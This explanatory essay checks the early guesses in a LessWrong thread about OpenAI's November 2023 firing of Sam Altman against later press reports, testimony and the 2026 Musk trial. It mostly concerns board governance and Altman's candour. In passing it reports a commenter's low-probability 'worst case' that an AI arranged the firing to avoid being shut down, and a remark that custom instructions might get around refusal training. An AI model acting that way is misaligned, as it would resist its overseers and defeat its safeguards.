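# The LessWrong thread on Sam Altman's firing, 17 November 2023, compared with what later came out

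## The firing and the thread that recorded it

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors explained the decision in one sentence. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave. Five days after the firing, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were losing their seats on the board.

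The news mattered especially to people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI, because OpenAI led the field, its directors had a formal duty to put a public mission ahead of profit, and two of them came from circles close to AI safety. Many people with this worry write on LessWrong, a web forum where members post essays and links, comment on them and vote on each other's contributions. Within the hour, one member had posted a link there to OpenAI's announcement. Members commented on it when almost nobody outside the boardroom knew why the board had acted. Press investigations, the directors' own accounts and sworn testimony have since supplied much of the missing information, so the commenters' guesses can now be checked.

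### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly software that can reason the way people do, benefits all of humanity. Fortune (2023) reported that by 2019 OpenAI's leaders had realised the research would need very large sums of money, and they created a subsidiary that could take investment. OpenAI capped each investor's return at a level negotiated in advance, and any return above the cap would go to the charity.

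The charity also kept control. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes the chain of ownership. The board ran the charity, OpenAI, Inc., which wholly owned a management company that controlled the for-profit side. At the bottom was the capped-profit company, OpenAI Global, LLC. Its majority owner was a holding company that pooled the stakes of the charity, the employees and the investors. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, had a minority economic interest in OpenAI Global and no seat on the board. It could not tell the directors what to do, as Confino (2023) pointed out during the crisis, and neither could anyone else, because the directors answered to no shareholders. OpenAI had written in its charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity."

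In 2023, OpenAI had rules to keep directors' financial interests from influencing their decisions. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only those without a stake could vote where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. In May 2025, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its capped-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (Axios, *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman*, 2025), which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' returns.

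Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three, the independent directors, held no equity. They were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, and that has funded much of the work on AI safety.

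By November 2023 OpenAI's board had shrunk from nine directors to six, which lowered the number of votes needed to remove Altman from five to four. The investors Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd had left earlier that year, and the board had not replaced them. Under the bylaws, a majority of the directors could remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting, and Sutskever and the independent directors provided the four votes.

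### From the video call to the return

Nothing public suggested that Altman would be fired. Earlier that month he had presented new products at OpenAI's first developer conference, and investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion.

On Friday 17 November, Altman and Brockman published their own account of the day's events. They wrote that Sutskever had texted Altman on Thursday night, asking to talk at noon on Friday. Altman joined a video call and found the whole board there except Brockman. Sutskever told him that the board was firing him and that the news would go out very soon. Brockman got a text from Sutskever at 12:19 and a link to a separate call four minutes later. On that call, he learned that he had lost his board seat but would keep his job. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who became interim chief executive, had known since Thursday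 night. As far as the two men knew, the rest of the management team found out after they did.

OpenAI (2023) put out the announcement at about the same time. After a "deliberative review process", the board wrote, it had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. It gave no example. The rest was mostly praise for Murati and a restatement of the mission. The board also wrote that Brockman would stay on and report to the new chief executive, but he resigned a few hours later. Three researchers resigned after him: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Szymon Sidor; and Aleksander Mądry, who had only recently taken charge of the team that prepares for severe risks from new models.

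By Saturday 18 November, reporters were writing that the board was discussing Altman's return, under pressure from Microsoft and other investors. In one version, the directors agreed in principle to resign and then let a deadline pass. It is unclear how much of this was true at the time. A LessWrong commenter noted that the sources seemed to be Altman's supporters, with nothing from the board's side. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the firing had not been a response to "malfeasance" and called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. A commenter copied his message into Larks's *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* (2023), a parallel discussion on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' site.

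On **Sunday 19 November** Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices for talks, Altman wearing a visitor's badge. Murati wanted to hire both of them back in some role. The directors were looking for someone else to run the company, and at least two technology executives reportedly turned them down. Late that evening they named Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive, the third person in the job since Friday morning. In a memo to staff signed by all four, the directors stood by the firing and cited Altman's "lack of transparency", but still gave no details.

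Shortly after midnight on **Monday 20 November**, news came that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. By breakfast time in California, OpenAI employees were circulating a letter in which they threatened to follow the two men unless the board resigned. In the end 745 of about 770 employees signed it, including Sutskever, who publicly apologised for his part in the firing.

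The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November, already Wednesday 22 November on the east coast. Altman returned as chief executive five days after losing the post (Fortune, 2024). Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, chaired a new initial board with the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors who had fired Altman to keep a seat. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats, and Altman agreed to an internal investigation of his conduct.

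### What the thread consists of

The thread opened at 12:42 on Friday afternoon, Pacific time, nineteen minutes after Sutskever sent Brockman the link to his call. *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* (Chan, 2023) is a linkpost, a forum post whose main content is a link to a page elsewhere. Chan wrote little more than "Basically just the title" and then quoted the central paragraphs of the board's announcement. His first edit added Brockman's removal as chairman and a list of the four remaining directors. His second added Altman's farewell message on Twitter and, at the end, the news that Brockman had also resigned. The post contains no argument, so any evidence about opinion in the thread is in the comments.

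LessWrong (2023) lists the post with 192 points and 75 comments, making it the twelfth most popular of that November. The posts ranked above it range from a survey of AI safety research programmes and a long conversation about when transformative AI might arrive to an essay on the effects of more parental supervision and less outdoor play.

One commenter followed the weekend closely by adding short lines to a single comment, each beginning with "Update". The first updates reported that Brockman had quit, that he and Altman had given their account, that three more people had resigned, that Altman was planning to launch something, and then that he might come back. The next was the single word "Tigris", the code name of a chip venture for which Altman had been seeking money. Later updates covered talks with the board, Murati's wish to rehire Altman and Brockman, and Shear's appointment, with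 the remark that Altman would not return. The commenter then noted many more resignations, which an insider had reported, and the new group at Microsoft, and ended with "total chaos".

The ticker stops at about 20 November. It does not record Altman's return, and its last entry on the question is that he would not be back. Other comments in the thread mention his return only as a possibility.

The most likely reason for the silence is that people had moved on to newer posts. LessWrong's list of posts for those days (2023) includes separate posts on Shear's appointment (9:40 on Sunday evening in California), the move to Microsoft (12:23 a.m.) and the staff letter (6:20 a.m.). An hour after the post on the letter, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published a digest called *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*, which drew 166 comments, more than twice as many as the original thread. On Tuesday several members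 published a dialogue on whether the firing had, on balance, lowered the risk of human extinction from AI. Much of the slower thinking therefore took place outside the thread, which contains the first reactions.

A good part of the comments is pasted news, including a long report on the staff meeting at which employees asked Sutskever whether the firing was a "coup", tweets by the technology journalist Kara Swisher, and live prediction markets on what would happen next. People also guessed at the cause, and several of their guesses contradict one another. Many comments are questions, such as whether anybody had collected the four directors' public statements on AI risk, and whether professional alignment researchers were as surprised as everyone else. Some comments are off topic, including a long exchange about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok and a suggestion that Altman was now free to run for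 governor of California.

### How far it can serve as evidence

The commenters were self-selected, and few of them claimed inside knowledge. When someone asked for an OpenAI employee to come forward anonymously, the person who replied began "Not from OpenAI but" and analysed the wording of the announcement. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, found the news "shocking" but added that they were not the most plugged-in person. Another commenter wondered whether the real insiders were keeping their opinions to themselves. That is quite possible, so readers can't take the balance of views in the thread as the balance among people who worked on AI safety.

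Some people visibly held things back. The question about the directors' public statements got the reply "A bit, not shareable", followed by a single line on each of the four. In another exchange, one commenter posted what employees had written about Altman on a workplace gossip site. A second suggested that it might be better to send such information privately to the forum's moderators, and the first replied that it was already public. The thread contains only what people were willing to write under their usual names about a powerful company where some of them had friends. Anything they wrote that week could also end up on Twitter, as comments from the EA Forum's thread did.

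Edited comments can also mix forecasts with hindsight. LessWrong lets people revise their comments, and several did so as the news changed. Most of these edits are harmless, such as an added link or a corrected name. One commenter, who had written that Sutskever should realise what he had done, later added that events had "vindicated" them a bit. That commenter labelled the addition as an edit, but other people may not have marked their changes.

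Plain-text copies of the thread also drop the commenters' names, the times and the votes. A remark from the first hour looks just like one from Sunday night unless it mentions something datable, such as Altman's visit to the office. The surviving copy of the EA Forum discussion keeps the names, times and votes. It shows a user called JWS making a string of confident statements about the board, retracting two of them on Monday morning as better reports came in, taking a rebuke for it from another member, and announcing a break from the forum. LessWrong commenters could have wavered in the same way, but a plain-text copy might not show it.

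The votes might have helped less than one would hope, because LessWrong's separate button for disagreement doesn't show which claim a reader disputes. One commenter, puzzled by how many people had pressed it, listed six claims from their own comment that readers might have been objecting to, including their doubt about language models and their praise of Sutskever. The only person who answered had not pressed the button, but explained where they disagreed.

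## What commenters thought had happened

The board's only stated reason for firing Altman was that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, which would fit almost any dispute between a chief executive and his directors. Some people looked for more clues in the announcement. In Larks's thread on the EA Forum, a member called Steve noted that the directors had praised Murati's experience in governance and pointed out that most of them held no equity in OpenAI. He wrote that they might be giving up profit for the sake of the mission, or might think the mission called for more speed, but he called all such readings "near-wild guesses". The LessWrong commenters relied more on press reports and on what they knew about the people involved.

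### Safety against commercial speed

The explanation with the most reporting behind it was that the directors thought Altman was commercialising the technology too fast to be safe. One commenter pasted a long passage from The Information, a technology news site. People with knowledge of the situation had told its reporters that the firing followed arguments among employees over whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. The reporters also quoted a transcript of the staff meeting, where Sutskever told employees he could understand why they might call the firing a coup, but that it was "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit". When someone asked whether "backroom removals" were a good way to govern such an important company, he agreed there was "a not ideal element to it".

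Those answers contain less about safety than they seem to. Sutskever did not mention a rushed product or a danger that Altman had ignored anywhere in the pasted passage. Employees read into the question about a coup the idea that he thought Altman was moving too quickly. The claim about internal arguments had better support, but employees can argue about safety for a long time without the board firing anyone over it.

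Kara Swisher's sources told her that the "profit direction" under Altman and the speed of development were at odds with a nonprofit side that wanted more caution. She named the 6 November developer conference as the moment when Altman pushed "too far, too fast". By Saturday, Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?* had already presented the same tweets and the same answers from Sutskever to a general technology audience.

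The conference was also the basis for what one commenter called "a wild (probably wrong) theory". Altman had announced custom GPTs there, versions of ChatGPT that customers could set up for their own purposes. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests partly by having people rate their answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The commenter reasoned that customers who could customise a model might be able to override this training, and that bad actors would end up with dangerous versions. The claim about overriding the training is weak, because people made a custom GPT by writing instructions and uploading files. This could not undo the model's training, though clever instructions might still get around it.

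The board had not mentioned safety, which was a problem for every version of the safety explanation. JWS, on the EA Forum, thought safety was the most likely reason for the firing and found it "really strange" that the board's language didn't reflect it. Ben Chancey saw no conflict, because the board might be accusing Altman of dishonesty about his safety commitments. In a scenario Lukas Gloor imagined, Altman calmed the most worried people by promising precautions later, but kept acting in ways that didn't fit the promises until nobody believed him. Gloor added that this would be hard to prove to outsiders, since Altman could always say he had planned to act later.

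Another member, titotal, was not satisfied with this. Boards rarely rebuke a departing chief executive in public and usually cite something bland, such as a "difference of vision". Since these directors had accused Altman of a lack of candour, titotal thought that either they could point to a definite deception by him and defend the accusation to their staff and to Microsoft, or they had mishandled the situation.

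### Reading the motive from the directors' beliefs

If the directors who fired Altman were motivated by fear of AI, they would presumably have been more afraid of it than he was. A LessWrong commenter asked about the directors' public statements and got a one-line answer about each. Toner was "an AI safety person". McCauley was on the board of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the main EA organisations. Sutskever led superalignment, OpenAI's project to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. D'Angelo had signed the CAIS statement.

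The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, had published that statement in May 2023. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) printed the statement, a single sentence of 22 words, in full. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS listed D'Angelo among them as chief executive of Quora and "board member, OpenAI".

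One commenter added "for completeness" that Sutskever and Murati had signed the AI extinction statement too. Someone then asked, "Didn't Sam Altman also sign it?" He had, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* named him first among the heads of leading AI companies who had signed.

That makes the signatures weak evidence of where anyone stood on 17 November. A signature would help to show which side someone was on only if people on one side were more likely to sign than people on the other. Sutskever and D'Angelo, who voted to fire Altman, signed the statement, and so did Altman himself. Murati, who first took Altman's job and then tried to bring him back, also signed. Nobody in the thread said whether Toner or McCauley had signed.

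The statement was also too short to divide people on the issues that mattered at OpenAI. Someone could agree with all of it and still want to release products quickly, believing that a careful company should stay ahead. An earlier open letter had called for a six-month pause in building more powerful models, and Altman criticised it for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He signed the CAIS statement, which did not ask for a pause.

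One commenter did find a difference. Brockman had not signed, which the commenter believed was "a purposeful choice". His not signing fits the safety reading, since he sided with Altman. But it is only one missing name, the commenter gave no source for this belief, and the board had wanted him to stay at the company.

Removing Altman took four votes, and D'Angelo's was the hardest to explain for anyone who thought fear of AI had driven the firing. A commenter pasted five of his recent posts from X, formerly Twitter, and they don't sound fearful. In August he wrote that it was "so incredible" to be living through the creation of AGI. In September he recommended an article by the AI researcher Nora Belrose on how attempts to pause AI research could backfire. In October he was pleased that small AI companies would be able to find large audiences and earn the money to train bigger models. Another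 commenter concluded that D'Angelo seemed "significantly not concerned with AI risk" and was surprised to learn that he sat on OpenAI's board, but allowed that this impression might be a misreading "based on vibes".

D'Angelo's connections, however, seemed to suggest that he was worried about AI safety. He was on the board of Asana, a software company whose co-founder, Dustin Moskovitz, funds Open Philanthropy, a large donor to AI safety work. Moskovitz had also signed the CAIS statement. But Lorenzo Buonanno mentioned on the EA Forum that the two men had worked together at Facebook from 2004 to 2008, where D'Angelo became chief technology officer. Old colleagues often sit on each other's boards, so D'Angelo may have joined Asana's without sharing Moskovitz's worries.

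There was better evidence that the other three directors were worried about AI. One commenter remembered Sutskever saying publicly that a failure of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) would essentially mean doom, and then found the source. Even so, the directors could have fired Altman for some other reason.

### Power, money and more remote possibilities

Swisher's sources had also told her that Sutskever was at the centre of the firing, and that he had won the board over after growing tension with Altman and Brockman over "role and influence". This account could be the whole explanation, or it could be true together with the safety story, since people who disagree about a company's direction often fight over who gets to set it.

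One commenter connected the firing with Sutskever's recent move to co-lead superalignment, which had made them feel that something was "weird inside OpenAI". Another argued that large organisations in general split into factions whose members promise to retaliate if a rival removes one of them. They said purges happen anyway, followed by harsh words, although both sides would lose less by negotiating. Somebody objected that factions usually do cooperate, or most corporations would barely function, and that a coup like this one was unprecedented. The theory could still describe rare failures of cooperation, but it can't explain why OpenAI had one that Friday.

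The commenter who made this objection had started the exchange by writing that the firing made sense given employee reviews on Blind, a site where people write anonymously about their employers. The reviews described poor communication across the company and possibly a toxic workplace. Poor communication would at least fit the board's complaint about candour, but general criticism of a workplace does not explain why directors would remove the chief executive without warning.

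One commenter's short list of "typical speculations" included undisclosed financial interests that Altman might have had in AGI itself, Worldcoin (a cryptocurrency project he co-founded) or Y Combinator (the start-up investor he used to run). The commenter gave no evidence for these. Some commenters raised private allegations about Altman, and others replied that the board's wording did not fit those allegations.

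Commenters had more to say about fraud against investors. The one who had analysed the announcement in place of an OpenAI employee thought it sounded as if the board might be protecting itself against securities fraud by Altman. Someone asked what kind of fraud. A self-described "just a guy" who sometimes read *Money Stuff*, Matt Levine's finance newsletter, replied that he had learned from it that nearly any misconduct at a public company can count as securities fraud, because the company sold shares without telling buyers about the misconduct.

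Another commenter replied that OpenAI had no public shares, so anyone with a grievance would find it easier to sue for ordinary fraud. Someone else pointed out that Microsoft did have public shares, and had lost about $40 billion in market value within fifteen minutes of the news. The point about public shares was not quite right, because American securities fraud law also covers private shares. A bigger problem for the theory was that nobody offered any evidence of fraud. In his message to staff on Saturday, Lightcap ruled out malfeasance and anything to do with OpenAI's "financial, business, safety or security/privacy practices". If he was right, this also counted against the safety explanation, though he was speaking for the company's management, not the board.

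Another possibility was that Altman had seen a worrying test result and hidden it from the board and the government. The commenter who raised it was asking which causes for the firing should change people's minds about the danger of AI, and thought this one would because everyone would want to know what the test had found. The commenter wrote that hiding the result would also be illegal under President Biden's executive order on AI. But the order was less than three weeks old, and the Commerce Department still had most of its ninety days to start requiring companies to report such results.

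Another commenter came to the idea that AGI was close by asking when firing Altman would have been worth the risk. The board could fire him only once. Microsoft would probably threaten to withdraw its money and computing power, and Altman's next company could then overtake a gutted OpenAI. Taking those risks "makes sense if you're at the precipice of AGI, but not before that". The comment reads more like a criticism of the board than a claim about its beliefs, and it is evidence that the board thought AGI was close only if the directors expected the backlash. On the EA Forum, Greg Colbourn used the same premise to defend the board. If AGI was imminent, he argued, even a delay of a few months while Altman set up a new company could matter a great deal, because governments might use the time to regulate.

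The most extreme suggestion was that an AI had arranged the firing, perhaps by winning the sympathy of some directors and getting them to remove the ones most likely to shut it down. The commenter gave this "worst case" a low probability, but offered it as a reply to people who say that we can always switch off a dangerous system.

### Anonymous insiders

Commenters quickly doubted a supposed insider who posted on Reddit on Friday. Writing as "someone close to the situation", this person claimed that engineers had warned about releasing products without adequate safety reviews, that Altman had ignored them, and that the board acted because his plan for a GPT store with revenue sharing "crossed a line". The writer gave no date, document or name that anybody could check.

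One LessWrong commenter read the person's other comments and decided that "the tone is wrong". Another thought it sounded like propaganda whether or not the writer worked at OpenAI. People on the EA Forum were more divided. Minh Nguyen, who pasted the full text there, called it speculation but found it plausible, having already thought the store was good for business and bad for alignment when it came out. Chris Leong had also found the first comment somewhat plausible, but lost confidence after reading the rest. Tone is a crude test, but there was little other evidence.

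One commenter passed on a tweet by someone who might have been a leaker, though the commenter was "not sure", and who expected more firings in a struggle between the for-profit and nonprofit sides of the company. Another commenter remembered the writer predicting more departures, which could just as well mean people leaving in protest.

The commenter who cited the Blind page, a discussion of Altman's reputation among OpenAI researchers, had also written that insiders seemed surprised and angry about the firing. Somebody replied by asking for evidence of what a large share of the employees thought of the new leadership, "rather than a small number of anonymous people" who might be allies of those the board had removed. This was the most useful request in the exchange, because a site like Blind attracts people with complaints, and people who talk to reporters during a dispute usually want one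 side to win.

Commenters were less suspicious of Swisher's sources, though these were also anonymous, and pasted her tweets with little comment. They had some reason to trust her, since she was an established reporter who presumably knew who her sources were, and she quoted both a person who called the firing a coup and one who called it the right move. Still, the two leading explanations in the thread, safety and influence, depended largely on people whose names and interests the commenters didn't know.

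### The surprise, and what it could show

One commenter from outside the field was struck that professional alignment researchers seemed as surprised as everyone else. Many people at Anthropic, a rival AI company, had links to LessWrong or shared its culture, and the commenter had expected the same of OpenAI to a lesser degree. The community's surprise made the commenter wonder whether very little information passed between OpenAI and the safety researchers outside it.

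The reply was that almost everyone at OpenAI had been surprised too, so the surprise was no evidence about how information flowed. The reply was right on that narrow point. The plan was a secret among four directors and, from Thursday night, Murati. Microsoft found out only moments before the public did. OpenAI's other employees didn't know about the plan, so they couldn't have told friends at other organisations, however freely they talked.

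The reply does not cover the quarrels that supposedly led to the firing. If employees had been arguing about safety, as The Information reported, researchers with friends at the company might have heard about it. Nobody in the thread said whether they had.

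## What later accounts said about the cause

### The first reports, November and December 2023

Like the commenters, OpenAI's managers spent the weekend after the firing asking why the board had removed Altman. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) printed Brad Lightcap's full Saturday message ruling out malfeasance. Lightcap wrote that the announcement "took us all by surprise" and that managers had since talked to the board several times to understand its reasons. His denial was therefore second-hand, and it came from a management team that wanted Altman back and needed to calm the staff and Microsoft.

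Emmett Shear heard the reasons from the directors who had just hired him. At 1 a.m. on Monday 20 November, Shear (2023) wrote on Twitter that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job. He wrote that the directors had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety" and that he would not have accepted the job without their support for selling OpenAI's models. Some LessWrong readers argued that Shear would have left out "specific" if safety had played no part at all, but one word is weak evidence for that. Shear later told an interviewer that he saw no significant difference between Altman's and the board's views on how soon powerful AI would arrive or how dangerous it was.

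The reasons given to staff sounded petty. A user of OpenAI's developer forum, in *What happened to the CEO topic*, quoted a press report that Sutskever had passed on two explanations from the board. Altman had allegedly given two people the same project, and had allegedly given two directors different opinions of the same employee. The user called both reasons "complete crap". According to Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023), many observers assumed there had to be a bigger reason. But the later accounts also included complaints of similar seriousness.

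On 21 November the New York Times reported that Altman had been trying to remove Toner from the board. In October she had co-written an academic paper that praised the caution of Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, and seemed to criticise OpenAI for adding to the hype about AI. Altman confronted her about it and then approached other directors, one at a time, about replacing her. The New Yorker reported in December that some of them compared what he had told them and concluded he had falsely claimed that they wanted her removed. A person familiar with Altman's view told the magazine that he admitted being "ham-fisted" but had not tried to manipulate the board.

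Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who posts on LessWrong, thought the dispute fully explained the firing, given how the board's votes were split. The six directors had been unable to agree on new members. Gwern put Altman, Brockman and Sutskever on one side and the three independent directors on the other. Without Toner, Altman's side would have had a three-to-two majority and could have filled the empty seats with people he chose. But in Gwern's account, Altman was wrong to count on Sutskever's support, and the independent directors used their majority to fire Altman before they could lose it.

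A reader pointed out that removing Toner would also have required a majority, so a three-to-three tie would have left her on the board. Gwern replied that Altman never meant to hold a vote, because an open vote would have meant admitting that the directors were fighting each other. Gwern thought Altman would instead have used the paper as leverage to get her out more quietly. This is plausible, but there was no vote to check it against.

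On 22 November, reporters described a secret project called Q*, which could supposedly do grade-school mathematics. Concerns about Altman's handling of it had reportedly reached the board shortly before the firing. The story fit the guess that the directors had seen something frightening. However, Toner did not mention Q* when she later gave the board's reasons, and Gwern came to treat belief in the Q* story as a sign that someone had not kept up with the reporting.

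The December reports pointed instead to complaints from Altman's colleagues. Two people familiar with the board's thinking told Time that senior leaders had told the directors they were worried about his behaviour and its effect on the company. The Washington Post reported that a small number of these leaders had complained of chaos and delays. The New York Times added that Sutskever had threatened to quit after Jakub Pachocki's promotion, and that directors thought Altman had not been forthcoming about Tigris, his chip venture. The sources were anonymous, and some of them probably spoke to more than one newspaper. Fortune (2025) later named Murati and Sutskever as two of the executives who had questioned whether Altman was right for the job.

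### The WilmerHale review and Toner's account

Altman had agreed to an investigation as part of the deal for his return. The same deal brought Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers onto the board, and a committee of the two chose the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI (2023) announced the choice that December.

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings. The firm found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the firing to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. Taylor told reporters there had been a "significant breakdown in trust" between the directors and both Altman and Brockman, according to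 Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

The words "did not mandate removal" mean only that the board was not obliged to fire Altman, though many people took them as an acquittal. The board could still have had good reasons to fire him, and the words leave open whether he had been candid. OpenAI released no written report, so outsiders could not see what WilmerHale had learned about his candor.

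Toner gave her side two months later on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She had lost her board seat over the decision and had an interest in defending it, but she knew first-hand what Altman had and had not told the directors. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying that he had withheld information for years, misrepresented what was happening at the company and "in some cases" lied outright.

In the extract that the EA Forum carried as *Helen Toner ex-OpenAI board member*, Toner said that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. ChatGPT became famous only after its release, so managers may not have thought the launch worth reporting. She also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while he kept presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company, which is harder to excuse. According to Gwern's summary, Altman explained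 that he had held the fund himself to save paperwork and had forgotten to transfer it.

Toner's third example was that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could hardly tell how well these were working. She also repeated the accusation that he had tried to push her off the board by "lying to other board members". Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted that this matched earlier newspaper reports. The match is weaker corroboration because the newspapers did not name their sources, who may have included the directors themselves.

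### Sutskever's memo

On 1 October 2025 Sutskever answered questions under oath in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against Altman and the company. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* contains the most detailed account of how the firing began.

Sutskever had been talking to the independent directors about Altman, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo and sent it to the three directors as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He kept the discussions from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make them disappear". On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered "Termination".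 He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

Ilya Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year". It had not seemed feasible until several directors left in quick succession, and he agreed that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

Gwern was right that the number of votes mattered. But in Gwern's account, Sutskever changed sides about two days before the firing, after seeing executives on Slack discuss getting rid of the company's ties to EA. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for a year, so he had not just changed sides. He also testified that he had found Toner's paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" and had at one point supported her removal, so Altman did have some support for removing her. The allegation in the newspapers was that Altman had also claimed McCauley's support.

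The memo was weakly sourced. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had earlier pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, has disputed a later press account of that departure. The memo suggested that the directors speak to two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but Sutskever didn't know whether the directors ever had. He had not spoken to several other people named in the memo himself, saying that it "didn't occur to me".

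One section of the memo was about the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which reviewed OpenAI's models for safety before release. Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought of the DSB's role in the release of GPT-4 Turbo. All the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not asked Kwon. Under questioning, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB or whether Altman had wanted it to, but that "back then, I thought I knew it."

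Sarah Eddy, who drew out these gaps, was representing OpenAI and wanted to weaken the memo, but Sutskever did concede them. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience, but he did not withdraw the accusations. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, only that he had learned how much first-hand knowledge matters. He did have some first-hand knowledge himself. Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run, and he regarded that as lying, though another colleague might have called it avoiding an argument.

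Sutskever had conflicting interests. He had left to found a rival company, but he still held a stake in OpenAI that had grown in value, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. The stake gave him a reason to play the memo down, which makes his testimony that he had meant what he wrote more credible.

### The New Yorker and the trial

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in the New Yorker. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reported that the investigation drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. According to the article, much of which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *OpenAI #16*, Sutskever had assembled about seventy pages of material, compared with the 52 in his deposition. The most likely explanation is that the larger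 figure includes his separate memo on Brockman, since the seventy pages concerned both Brockman and Altman, but nobody has confirmed this.

Farrow and Marantz wrote that neither Sutskever's documents nor Amodei's contained "a smoking gun". They found many smaller allegations, including that Altman had offered the same job to two people, told contradictory stories about who should appear on a live stream, and been deceptive about safety requirements. Sutskever had concluded that such behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI".

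The reporters also wrote that Microsoft had released an early ChatGPT model in India before finishing a mandatory safety review. Altman did not mention this in many hours of briefing the board, and McCauley heard about it only when an employee pulled her aside after a meeting. This is the clearest public example of the kind of omission Toner had described.

Altman told the reporters he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings of the WilmerHale review. An anonymous person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie".

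A jury heard Musk's case in April and May 2026. His lawyers were trying to show that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, and testimony that its chief executive had deceived the charity's directors helped them. In a video recording, Toner said the directors had talked of "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause". Fortune (2026) reported that the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. One starting point was Sutskever bringing his worries to Toner, according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026).

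Jurors also watched McCauley's recorded testimony. In her view, Altman's deceptions had fostered a toxic culture of lying (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*). Murati complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*).

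Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about "the misunderstandings", according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Molo opened his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied "I believe so". Molo then listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as people who had sworn that Altman lied to or misled them. The Mendocino Voice reported that Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it.

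Four former colleagues testified under oath that Altman had misled people, and he disagreed. Their accounts partly relied on one another. Sutskever got most of his evidence from Murati, and the directors got much of theirs from Sutskever and other executives. The memo's versions of the DSB accusation and the Y Combinator story both rely on Murati's account. Toner and McCauley were better placed to testify about what the board never heard, and Murati about what Altman had told her directly.

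On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations. It did not decide whether Altman had deceived the board or why the directors fired him.

### The thread's explanations, checked

The best-supported explanation is the one the board published on the first afternoon, that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. All four witnesses described a problem with honesty, and even WilmerHale found that trust had broken down. Most commenters had read the board's statement as a cover for something else. The commenter who cited anonymous employee reviews about poor communication was closer to the board's explanation than those who proposed more dramatic theories.

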